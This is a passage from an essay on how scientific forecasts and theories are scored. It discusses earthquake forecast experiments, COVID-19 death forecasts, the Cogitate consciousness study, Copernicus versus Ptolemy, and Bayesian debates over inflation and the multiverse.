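The two kinds of test disagreed most clearly when *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) added UCERF2, a model experts had developed for official estimates of earthquake hazard. Its developers worked on it during the first five-year period, so it truly forecast only 2011–2015. The table leaves out aftershocks.

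| Period | Earthquakes | Helmstetter's forecast | UCERF2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 17 | Passed | Passed | Helmstetter's significantly better |
| 2011–2015 | 12 | Failed on number | Passed | No significant difference |
| 2006–2015 | 29 | Failed on number | Passed | Helmstetter's significantly better |

In the first row, both forecasts passed every test, so only the comparison distinguished them. In the last row, a forecast that had failed a test beat one that had passed every test.

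This can happen because the pass-or-fail tests compare how well each forecast did with how well it would be expected to do if it were correct. Suppose a region has 100 cells. A vague forecast gives every cell the same chance of being where the next earthquake strikes. A sharp forecast gives ten of the cells a combined chance of 90 per cent and the other 90 cells a combined chance of 10 per cent. Of the next 40 earthquakes, 30 strike the ten favoured cells. If the sharp forecast were correct, the expected number would be 36 and the chance of 30 or fewer would be about 1 in 200, so it fails. The vague forecast cannot fail, because it makes every arrangement of the 40 earthquakes equally probable.

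Yet the sharp forecast was far more useful. It gave nine times as much probability as the vague one to the locations of 30 earthquakes, and a ninth as much to the locations of the other ten. Overall, it gave the data 9²⁰ times as much probability, or 3 times as much per earthquake, which is an information gain of 1.1 for each.

Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, found a similar pattern in the 40 earthquakes of 2011–2020, including aftershocks. Helmstetter's forecast failed the standard number test, the location test, and a test of locations and magnitudes together, but none of the 21 other forecasts was significantly more informative than it. One of them, by John Ebel's team, averaged past earthquakes over very large blocks and passed the test of locations and magnitudes. Helmstetter's forecast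 still scored 2.95 higher per earthquake, a factor of about 19. Part of this gap arose because Ebel's team had expected about 150 earthquakes in the decade, and the test their forecast passed ignores the total number of earthquakes.

Scientists can also rank forecasts when all of them fail. In *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) found that no forecast adequately reproduced the clustering of earthquakes, but that those using information about faults came closer.

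### Combinations that worked only in hindsight

Most of the forecasts that Bayona and colleagues tested in 2022 were combinations. Seismologists had made these after the RELM experiment by raising or lowering the rate in each cell of Helmstetter's forecast, based on another forecast for that cell. They used the earthquakes of 2006–2010 to fit two parameters for each added forecast and one for the overall rate. They then reduced the resulting scores by a version of Akaike's penalty. The table shows the information gain per earthquake over Helmstetter's forecast alone.

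| Forecast added to Helmstetter's | 2006–2010, in hindsight | 2011–2020, as a true forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD (movements of the Earth's crust) | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| PI (fluctuating activity) | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| SHEN (deformation of the ground) | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

All three combinations scored better than Helmstetter's forecast on past earthquakes but worse on new ones. Penalizing adjustable quantities therefore gave too little protection against overfitting. The seismologists had only 31 earthquakes to fit, and only 22 for the combinations that covered southern California. Bayona and colleagues suggest that the best way to combine the forecasts also changed from one period to the next, which no penalty of this kind accounts for.

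### What the verdicts took for granted

On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 struck the same cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. The Poisson formula, which treats earthquakes as independent even though one often triggers others, gave Helmstetter's forecast a log score of about −20 for that cell alone. Bayona and colleagues also used a formula that depends only on whether a cell had any earthquakes, and got a score of about −6. The forecast still failed the location test, so clustering was not its only problem.

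In other cases the choice of formula changed the result. RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, ran 27 models that automatically forecast the next day's earthquakes in California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting 51,625 forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between August 2007 and August 2018. Of the 21 models it concentrated on, only two passed the number test with the Poisson formula, but 20 passed with the negative binomial formula, which allows for more variation in the number of earthquakes.

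The forecasts and the earthquakes had not changed, so the verdict on 18 models depended on an auxiliary assumption. The second formula describes clustered earthquakes better, but its wider distribution also makes the test easier to pass. The number test was therefore little help in choosing among the 20 models.

The comparison was more informative. Its benchmark was a version of Helmstetter's forecast, which stays the same every day. The gains below are per cell in which earthquakes occurred.

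| Period | Most informative model | Information gain over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | STEP | 1.25 |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | STEP and ETAS-SMOOTHING-V0 | 5.85 |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | STEPJAVA | 2.12 |
| Jul – Oct 2012 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | ETAS-HW-KERNEL-M2 | 4.16 |
| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | ETAS-PPE-M2 | 1.91 |

STEP and ETAS are families of models that use recent earthquakes to forecast aftershocks. Their advantage over the benchmark was greatest when there were large earthquakes, because the benchmark could not be updated after them. The two leading models in the second row, STEP and the ETAS model, had some of the poorest results on location. STEP concentrated its forecasts in too few cells, and the ETAS model spread them too widely.

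Newer models led the later periods, which suggests that earthquake forecasting is improving, but STEP was never tested against those models because the organisers had retired it by 2013. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer official model over the same years and found that it beat the older models in most periods, though not during swarms (clusters without one dominant earthquake). In such a test, the model uses only earthquakes that occurred before each forecast period, but the model's makers may already know what happened next.

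The scores don't establish how well the models forecast large earthquakes, which is what matters most to the public. In the 2026 study, every model available at the time forecast too few earthquakes on the days when the four most active sequences began. Only four of the 29 main earthquakes in Strader and colleagues' ten-year comparison reached magnitude 6. Helmstetter's method may also have benefited from a lack of large earthquakes on California's major known faults. Bayona and colleagues suggested in 2022 that forecasts based on faults and ground movement could do relatively better once such earthquakes occur.

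### Scoring forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Epidemiologists got results much faster, because new figures came out every week. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Among other things, teams forecast how many deaths each state would report in each of the coming weeks. For each forecast, a team gave a median and 11 intervals meant to contain the outcome with probabilities from 10 to 98 per cent.

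The log score needs the probability of the exact outcome, which these intervals do not supply. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them instead. An interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α gets

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

so a team pays for a wide interval and pays again if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80 per cent interval, α is 0.2, and each death outside the interval costs 10 points. The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m. If y is the outcome,

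weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + sum over intervals of (α/2) × (interval score)] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better, and the rule is proper. Suppose two teams each give a median of 100 deaths and one 80 per cent interval.

| 80 per cent interval | Score if 105 people die | Score if 130 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| 60 to 140 | 7.0 | 15.3 |

The narrow interval does better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. Neither outcome contradicts either forecast.

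The teams did not all forecast the same places and weeks, so comparing their simple average scores would be unfair. A team that joined only in quiet weeks would have small errors, and therefore a low score, because there were few deaths to predict. The Hub's analysts therefore compared the models in pairs. As *The influence of ensemble size and composition* explains, this method takes the ratio of two models' average scores on the forecasts they have in common, then averages each model's ratios against all the others.

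### How stable was the ranking?

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, ranked 27 models on their forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. About two-thirds did better than a simple baseline, and the rest did worse. The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's and based its prediction intervals on past changes. Forecasts were also less accurate further ahead, with errors at 20 weeks three to five times as large as errors at one week.

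A model could rank well in one state or month and badly in another. Some models often ranked near the top and often near the bottom because their intervals were too narrow, like the first one in the table. The Hub's own combination of the models was the most consistently accurate. Some individual models made the best forecast more often, but the combination ranked in the top half more reliably.

The ranking also depended on the scoring method. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, judged 22 models by a method designed for human experts, which rewards calibration and informative intervals separately. In their results for 2021, most models did worse than a naive baseline. They also found that models with good central forecasts did not necessarily have trustworthy intervals. The two studies covered different periods, so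 the scoring method may not explain the whole difference, but whether a model beats the baseline is clearly not fixed.

### Why did the combination do so well?

The Hub at first averaged the teams' forecasts at each quantile and later took their median. Such combinations succeed partly because of arithmetic. Suppose two models predict 80 and 130 deaths, and 100 people die. Their errors are 20 and 30, but the average prediction, 105, is off by only 5. If they had predicted 120 and 130, the average prediction would have been off by 25, which is the average of their errors. So averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, and the average prediction's error is never larger than the average of the individual errors. The same is true of the weighted interval score when teams' quantiles are averaged.

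This guarantees only that the combination beats the average member on that score, not that it beats most members. To beat most of them, it needs members whose errors differ or whose good and bad weeks come at different times. Both conditions were plausible in the pandemic, when teams used very different methods. A median lacks the guarantee, but a single extreme forecast barely changes it.

Giving more weight to the models with the best records helps only if those records are a good guide to the next few weeks. FluSight, the US programme for forecasting influenza, still uses an unweighted median, and *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* describes its performance over past seasons as robust. In the Californian earthquake tests, combinations that weighted models by their records did not outperform the models they combined.

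These grades were more useful to a hospital planning its staffing than a verdict of true or false on each model. They identified a forecast that was usually good and showed how quickly accuracy declined. But they did not show why a model had failed. A team that was right about how the virus spreads but wrong about whether people would stay at home could get the same score as a team that made the opposite mistake. A good score also doesn't show whether a combination of models explains anything.

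### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate collaboration tested two theories about how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it to other areas, a process supporters call ignition. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain.

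Leading supporters of both theories worked with researchers committed to neither. They agreed in advance which results would count for or against each theory, and published their protocol as Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues' *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

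Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported mixed results for both theories.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Prefrontal activity carries information about what the person sees | Partly: the kind of image, but not some other features |
| Workspace | Ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears | Found at the start, generally missing at the end |
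| Workspace | Brief synchronisation between frontal and visual areas | Some found |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back carry information about what the person sees | Found |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Found |
| Integrated information | Lasting synchronisation within areas at the back | Not found |

Each theory had failed a prediction that its own supporters had chosen, so a strict falsificationist would class both as refuted. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the organisers instead treated the failures as a "soft" falsification in Lakatos's sense, which counts against a research programme without ending it.

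### How did each side respond?

Supporters of the workspace theory emphasised the ignition at the start of each image. They suggested that participants might not have paid attention to the image's disappearance, in which case the theory would not predict a second ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitive instruments can't explain the missing response, because other areas responded clearly when the image disappeared, and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. This is a good answer to doubts about the measurements, but it does not settle whether participants were conscious of the disappearance, because nobody asked them on each trial.

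Supporters of integrated information theory counted the lasting activity at the back of the brain as evidence for it. They said the electrodes, which surgeons had placed for medical reasons, covered too little of the relevant areas to detect the missing synchronisation. Both sides therefore blamed an auxiliary assumption, as the Duhem problem allows. Both replies are testable, so neither is an empty excuse by Popper's rule, but each side had accepted the design before it saw the results.

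Critics also doubted whether the experiment had tested the theories. In September 2023, after the team had announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the predictions had little logical connection to the theory's central claims. If they were right, neither the successful predictions nor the failed one provided much evidence about the theory.

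*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects in which opponents had worked together. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The sample included only people who had completed a project, so the findings may be too favourable.

### Could researchers have scored the theories instead?

Ferrante and colleagues called for a quantitative framework for testing theories, and Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston had already proposed one in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (2023). They argue that a preoccupation with falsification has held adversarial collaborations back, because it makes researchers look for a single decisive experiment. In their approach, each side turns its theory into a model that assigns probabilities to the possible data. Researchers then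 compare the models using Bayes factors and add up the evidence across studies, including studies that would not be decisive on their own.

The following invented probabilities show how this could work for three of the Cogitate results. Suppose both sides had agreed on these probabilities beforehand, and that the results are independent given either theory.

| Result | Probability on workspace theory | Probability on integrated information theory | Factor in favour of integrated information theory |
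|---|---|---|---|
| No ignition when the image disappears | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Lasting activity at the back | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| No lasting synchronisation at the back | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The product is about 2, so these results would have favoured integrated information theory by 2 to 1. Evidence this weak would hardly change the mind of anyone with a firm opinion.

If supporters of the workspace theory had said beforehand that participants might not notice the disappearance, and had given a second ignition a probability of only 0.6, the first factor would have fallen from 4.5 to 2.25, and the three results together would have favoured neither theory. But a second ignition, had it occurred, would then have favoured the workspace theory by a factor of 6 instead of 8. Stating probabilities in advance therefore deals with excuses better than a pass-or-fail criterion does, because a theorist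 who allows for things that could go wrong gets less support from a success.

The method has no rule for choosing the probabilities. The researchers would be scoring a particular model of each theory, and a theory's supporters could still reject its model after it lost. Both theories could also be wrong. Each missed an important prediction, and those pass-or-fail results are a clearer warning of that than odds of 2 to 1.

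Researchers are planning further tests of rival theories. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares integrated information theory with two other rivals that a new collaboration is testing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the original two theories in mice and non-human primates. If both sides stated probabilities for the possible results of these experiments, researchers could multiply the new factors by those from the human study. With only pass-or-fail criteria, they would have a longer list of successes and failures for each theory but no agreed way to weigh them.

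## What can a predictive score not measure?

In the contests over earthquakes and COVID-19 deaths, the organisers chose what to score, and every team forecast the same kind of event. Rival theories are often less alike. One may cover events that the other ignores, or they may differ mainly in what they explain. A ranking by predictive success can then leave out differences in scope or explanation that scientists care about.

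### Was Copernicus more accurate than Ptolemy?

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, described the sun, moon and planets as circling a stationary Earth. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a rival system in which the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. Astronomers eventually chose the sun-centred system, although Copernicus's version was not much more accurate than Ptolemy's at predicting the positions of the planets.

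At first, Copernicus's system was not clearly better than Ptolemy's. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century almanacs with modern calculations of the planets' positions. His *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) reports that almanacs based on Ptolemy's system sometimes misplaced Mars by 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full moon. Tables based on Copernicus's system were wrong by nearly 5 degrees in 1593, and Physics Today (2011) shows that their errors for Mars closely repeated every 32 years. The new system was not simpler in its details either, since Copernicus needed 18 circles to calculate the positions of the sun, moon and planets along the zodiac, while Ptolemy needed 15.

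Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* explains that the Earth-centred and sun-centred systems are nearly equivalent geometrically, so changing the centre does not by itself improve the predictions. Any improvement had to come from better figures for the orbits.

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both sets of predictions with his own observations between 1564 and 1601. The counts in the table come from *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, published in Inference. Longitude is a body's position along the sun's yearly path through the stars, and latitude is its distance from that path.

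| What Tycho compared | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 30 | 116 | 2 |
| Longitude of the sun | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| All longitudes | 122 | 172 | 7 |
| Latitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 84 | 46 | 2 |
| All latitudes | 118 | 76 | 4 |

Copernicus wins easily on the longitudes of the outer planets but loses on their latitudes. Over all 499 comparisons, he wins only 248 to 240.

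These counts don't measure the size of the errors. Ptolemy's system was closer for Saturn's longitude 16 times, but 15 of those were in 1600, when the difference was 5 arcminutes (a twelfth of a degree) or less. When Copernicus's system was closer, the difference was typically about 2 degrees. Copernicus's system would therefore compare better for Saturn if the errors were averaged. The comparisons are also far from independent, since Tycho often checked the same body on several nights in a row.

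*Inference* concludes that astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory. This is true for astronomers who cared most about the longitudes of the outer planets, but someone who needed latitudes could have used the same recorded observations to defend Ptolemy.

A score also depends on how people turn a theory into numbers. One set of tables based on Copernicus's theory was wrong by 2 minutes about the start of a lunar eclipse in 1584, and a later edition of the same tables was wrong by 1 hour and 41 minutes. Ptolemy's system used two equal shifts to allow for planetary orbits not being perfect circles centred on the sun. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) shows that shifts in the ratio 5 to 3 would have made the model substantially more precise, which might have delayed its rejection.

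Tycho proposed a third system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary Earth. If the orbits have the same sizes and speeds as in Copernicus's system, each planet appears in the same direction from Earth in both systems. So no record of planetary positions, however long, could give either system a better score.

Gingerich thinks Copernicus was attracted by a more unified picture. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer can enlarge or shrink one planet's orbit without changing the others, whereas Copernicus's system fixes the relative sizes of the orbits. Copernicus compared the older astronomy to a body assembled from unrelated hands, feet and heads, "monster rather than man".

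But the fixed sizes were also predictions. They imply that Mars sometimes comes much closer to the Earth than the sun does. Tycho tried to measure this and thought he had succeeded, but according to Physics Today his result came from errors in a table he used to correct for the bending of light in the air. So some of what the scores left out was a prediction that nobody could yet test properly.

### Do experiments test explanations?

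The physicist David Deutsch thinks that science is about explanations, and that predictions matter because they help us find faults in them. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he builds on Popper's account, arguing that theories have no probabilities and that successful predictions never support them. He considers an explanation bad to the extent that it fails to account for what it is supposed to explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything.

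On this view, a failed prediction creates a problem for a theory but doesn't refute it by itself. Scientists can tentatively count a theory as refuted when it is no longer a good explanation and a rival gives a good explanation of at least as much. Physicists once measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Nobody found a good explanation that involved new laws of physics, and the result turned out to come from a badly attached optical cable.

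Deutsch also describes how a theory can be refuted by results that it allows. Suppose that theory D predicts that an experiment will always give result 1, while theory E implies only that one of ten results will occur, without giving them probabilities. Result 2 would contradict D. If the experiment gives result 1 every time, the results are consistent with both theories, but only D explains the regularity. E is then refuted, provided that D is otherwise a good explanation.

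A scoring rule can't handle this case as it stands, because E assigns no probabilities. If we give each of the ten results a probability of 1/10 under E, five repetitions of result 1 favour D by 100,000 to 1. This agrees with Deutsch's verdict, but the ratio depends on probabilities that were not part of E.

Deutsch also has an answer to the rigged law. He points out that a formula that fits the data is not an explanation, and that scientists are lucky to have even two good explanations of the same thing. In *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll describes a similar theory, in which gravity follows Einstein's theory until 2100 and then becomes repulsive. Carroll would give this theory a very low prior because it is needlessly complicated. Deutsch could reject it because nothing explains the change and any other date would fit just as well. Neither relies on the theory's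 predictive record, which is the same as Einstein's.

Deutsch's account is less helpful when results are a matter of degree. He does not specify how many repetitions count as a regularity, or how large a discrepancy counts as a problem. If scientists disagree about a statistical test, he suggests repeating the experiment until the tests agree. This works for a coin that has landed heads 540 times in 1,000 tosses, but not for a pandemic, which epidemiologists can't repeat.

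There is also a good case for trusting an explanation only if it predicts well. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained why there were exactly six planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits. The explanation was elegant and hard to adapt, since there are only five such solids, but it was wrong. Kepler later found that planets move in ellipses, which made the sun-centred system far more accurate. He wrongly attributed the ellipses to a magnetic force from the sun. The ellipses outlasted his explanation of them because they predicted so well.

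Deutsch writes that we "rightly expect" the predictions of quantum theory and general relativity to come true in any experiment now proposed, although the two theories are inconsistent and at least one must be false. His reason is that neither has a rival that explains as much. A defender of scoring would say we expect this because of the theories' predictive records. The two answers are related, because every successful prediction adds to what a rival would have to explain. But if two theories explain equally well and only one has passed many precise tests, Deutsch's account, like Popper's, gives an engineer no reason to rely on that one.

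### When theories cover different events

Deutsch requires a successful rival to explain at least as much as the theory it replaces, but a predictive score does not include this requirement. Suppose a narrow theory forecasts rain only for town A, and a broad theory forecasts it for towns A and B. The table shows the probability that each theory gave to what happened on each of ten days.

| | Town A | Town B | Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Total log score (higher is better) |
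|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow theory | 0.8 | no forecast | 0.04 | −2.23 |
| Broad theory | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.085 | −6.16 |

The narrow theory scores better by both rules. But the broad theory did better in town A, where both made forecasts, and it beat a coin toss in town B, where the narrow theory made none. Its overall score is worse only because it also covers town B, where forecasting is harder. The total log score is especially misleading, since a theory that forecasts nothing has a total of 0, the best possible.

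As with the COVID-19 forecasts, a fair comparison starts with the events that both theories forecast. The data from town A were (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, times as probable under the broad theory as under the narrow one. To credit the broad theory for town B as well, we need a benchmark for how people would forecast there without it. If they would toss a coin, we can add forecasts of 50 per cent to the narrow theory, and the broad theory's advantage grows to a factor of about 20. With a better benchmark the advantage would be smaller, so the value of forecasting more events depends on what other forecasts are available.

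This repair does not always favour broad theories. If the narrow theory had given 0.9 in town A and the broad theory 0.8, a patchwork that used the narrow theory in A and the broad one in B would have scored best. A farmer should use the patchwork, but someone who wants to know why it rains may still prefer the broad theory, and has to count its unity as an advantage separate from its predictive score.

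Some theories, such as general relativity and natural selection, don't predict any of the same events. Nobody can rank these two by comparing their forecasts, but scientists don't have to choose between them.

### Do Bayes factors reward vagueness?

A theory can also avoid failure by allowing almost any result. Cosmic inflation is the hypothesis that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first fraction of a second, and cosmologists have proposed well over a hundred versions of it. In *Bayesian evidence and predictivity of the inflationary paradigm*, Gubitosi, Lagos and colleagues (2015) complain that physicists advertised two sets of measurements as proof of inflation even though they seemed to contradict each other. They argue that Bayes factors penalize flexibility too little when applied to such a paradigm, their term for a collection of related models.

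In their toy example, an exact model predicts that some quantity is 0.5, while a flexible model allows every value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The typical measurement error is 0.02. For a measurement x, the exact model's probability density is

exp[−(x − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.02²)] / [0.02 × √(2π)]

and the flexible model's is about 1, except near the ends of its range.

| Measurement | Density on the exact model | Bayes factor |
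|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19.9 | 20 to 1 for the exact model |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.1 to 1 for the flexible model |
| 0.40 | 0.00007 | 13,000 to 1 for the flexible model |

Gubitosi and colleagues used a measurement of 0.4. The first row is a counterexample to their claim that models which are hard to falsify are "always favoured by the Bayes factor". Their example does show the usual asymmetry between success and failure, since success can favour the exact model by a factor of at most 20, while failure can count against it by a far larger one.

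The usual reply is that averaging over the possible values has already penalised the flexible model, which is why its density is 1 instead of 20. If the true value is 0.5, the exact model will win more than 98 per cent of the time. With a measurement of 0.4, the exact model ought to lose, because its prediction is off by five standard deviations.

Gubitosi and colleagues want to penalise vagueness as heavily as error. They define a model's predictivity, P, as the share of all the measurements we might have made that would have counted badly against it. In the toy example, these are measurements with a density below about 37 per cent of the model's maximum. They then multiply the model's prior by

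exp[−(1 − P)² / P²]

which is close to 1 for a very predictive model and close to 0 for a very vague one.

They suppose that the measurement could have been anything from −0.1 to 1.1, which gives the exact model a predictivity of 0.953. They print 0.054 for the flexible model, but their formula gives 0.155. A misplaced decimal point would account for the difference. The table uses the correct figure and adds two wider ranges, again for a measurement of 0.4.

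| Measurements we might have made | P, exact model | P, flexible model | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 500 million to 1 for the exact model |
| −0.25 to 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 175 to 1 for the flexible model |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 4,700 to 1 for the flexible model |

In the first row, the penalty gives overwhelming support to a model whose only prediction failed. In the other rows, the result is the opposite, although the models and the measurement are the same. Gubitosi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the chosen range and that their method introduces new subjectivity.

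In *I'll take Bayes over Popper any day* (2015), the physicist Ted Bunn objects that proponents of the penalty for theories that are hard to falsify started from the conclusion they wanted and changed the method to reach it. The universe may have begun with inflation whether or not inflation is easy to falsify. This is a good objection, although Bayes's theorem allows the penalty because it leaves the priors open. Predictivity also depends on the precision of the instruments, so with the penalty, a better telescope would change a theory's probability before anyone had used it. Predictivity makes more sense as a separate grade, like Popper's testability, reported alongside the Bayes factor.

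Predictivity is informative about inflation when it is treated as a separate grade. Gubitosi and colleagues studied 85 simple models and two measurable features of the early universe. Inflation as a whole had a predictivity of 0.31, meaning that about a third of the results they considered possible would have counted badly against it. Higgs inflation, one version of it, had a predictivity of 0.73. The Bayes factor favoured Higgs inflation over inflation as a whole by only 2.5 to 1, and a penalty for low predictivity raised the odds to about 300 to 1. But they admit that they picked Higgs inflation after seeing the data, and they present the comparison only as hypothetical.

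The measure can also favor inflation. *Bayes' Theorem, Inflation, and the Ekpyrotic Universe* (2022) used it to compare inflation with a model from a rival paradigm, in which the universe contracted before it expanded, and found a very strong preference for inflation.

### Can evidence support a multiverse?

In many versions of inflation, the rapid expansion ends in some regions and continues in others. This produces a multiverse, a collection of regions where conditions, and perhaps the local laws of physics, differ from ours. Most of these regions are so far away that their light can never reach us, and critics say a hypothesis about them isn't science.

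Carroll replies that some theories are compatible with every conceivable observation, while others make definite claims that we happen to be unable to check. The second kind might be true and can affect how we explain what we see. Some multiverse models are partly testable. If another region had collided with ours, it could have left circular marks in the radiation that remains from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set limits on the models.

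Carroll's main example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Before 1998 physicists knew that it was far smaller than their theories suggested, and many expected some mechanism to make it exactly zero. In 1987 Steven Weinberg had argued that in a multiverse the constant should vary from region to region. Galaxies, and therefore observers, can exist only where it is small, but it has no reason to be zero there. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small positive constant explains most easily. The table shows the reasoning with invented probabilities.

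| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the 1998 result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some mechanism makes the constant zero | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Some mechanism makes it small but not zero | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| It varies across a multiverse | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The multiverse becomes much more probable although nobody has observed another region. Part of the increase comes from eliminating the hypothesis that had been most probable. If the two remaining hypotheses had made the result equally probable, the multiverse's probability would still have risen to 0.33.

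The figure of 0.5 is the weak point, because calculating it requires a rule for how common different conditions are across a multiverse that may be infinite. Physicists have proposed several rules, and Carroll admits that it is hard to imagine an experiment that would identify the right one. If the probability were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the multiverse would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. Without an agreed rule, the 1998 result doesn't give the multiverse a definite score.

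The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* in 2014 that theories like the multiverse undermine the integrity of physics. They were responding partly to an essay in which Carroll proposed retiring the idea of falsifiability. In a blog post also called *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll quotes their charge that he wanted to "weaken the testability requirement for fundamental physics". He denies the charge and says nobody thinks elegance is enough. In a comment below the post, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complains that Carroll is attacking a naive argument about falsifiability that his critics do not make.

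Another defence, made in *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014), is that the multiverse is a consequence of theories we can test, rather than a theory itself. General relativity similarly describes the inside of black holes, though nobody could ever report back from there. The defence works if the tested theory implies a multiverse and no equally good theory makes the same predictions without one. But the case for a multiverse usually relies on string theory as well as inflation, and the evidence for both is much weaker than the evidence for general relativity, which has passed many precise tests.

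Theories that differ only about regions we can't observe will always get the same predictive score, so any preference between them has to come from their priors. Carroll bases these priors on qualities such as simplicity, scope and consistency with other theories, and he accepts that after another century of progress, physicists might still put the probability of a multiverse between 0.2 and 0.8. He is right that an unobservable region can still be real and relevant, and Ellis and Silk have good reason to worry about how little the data can settle.
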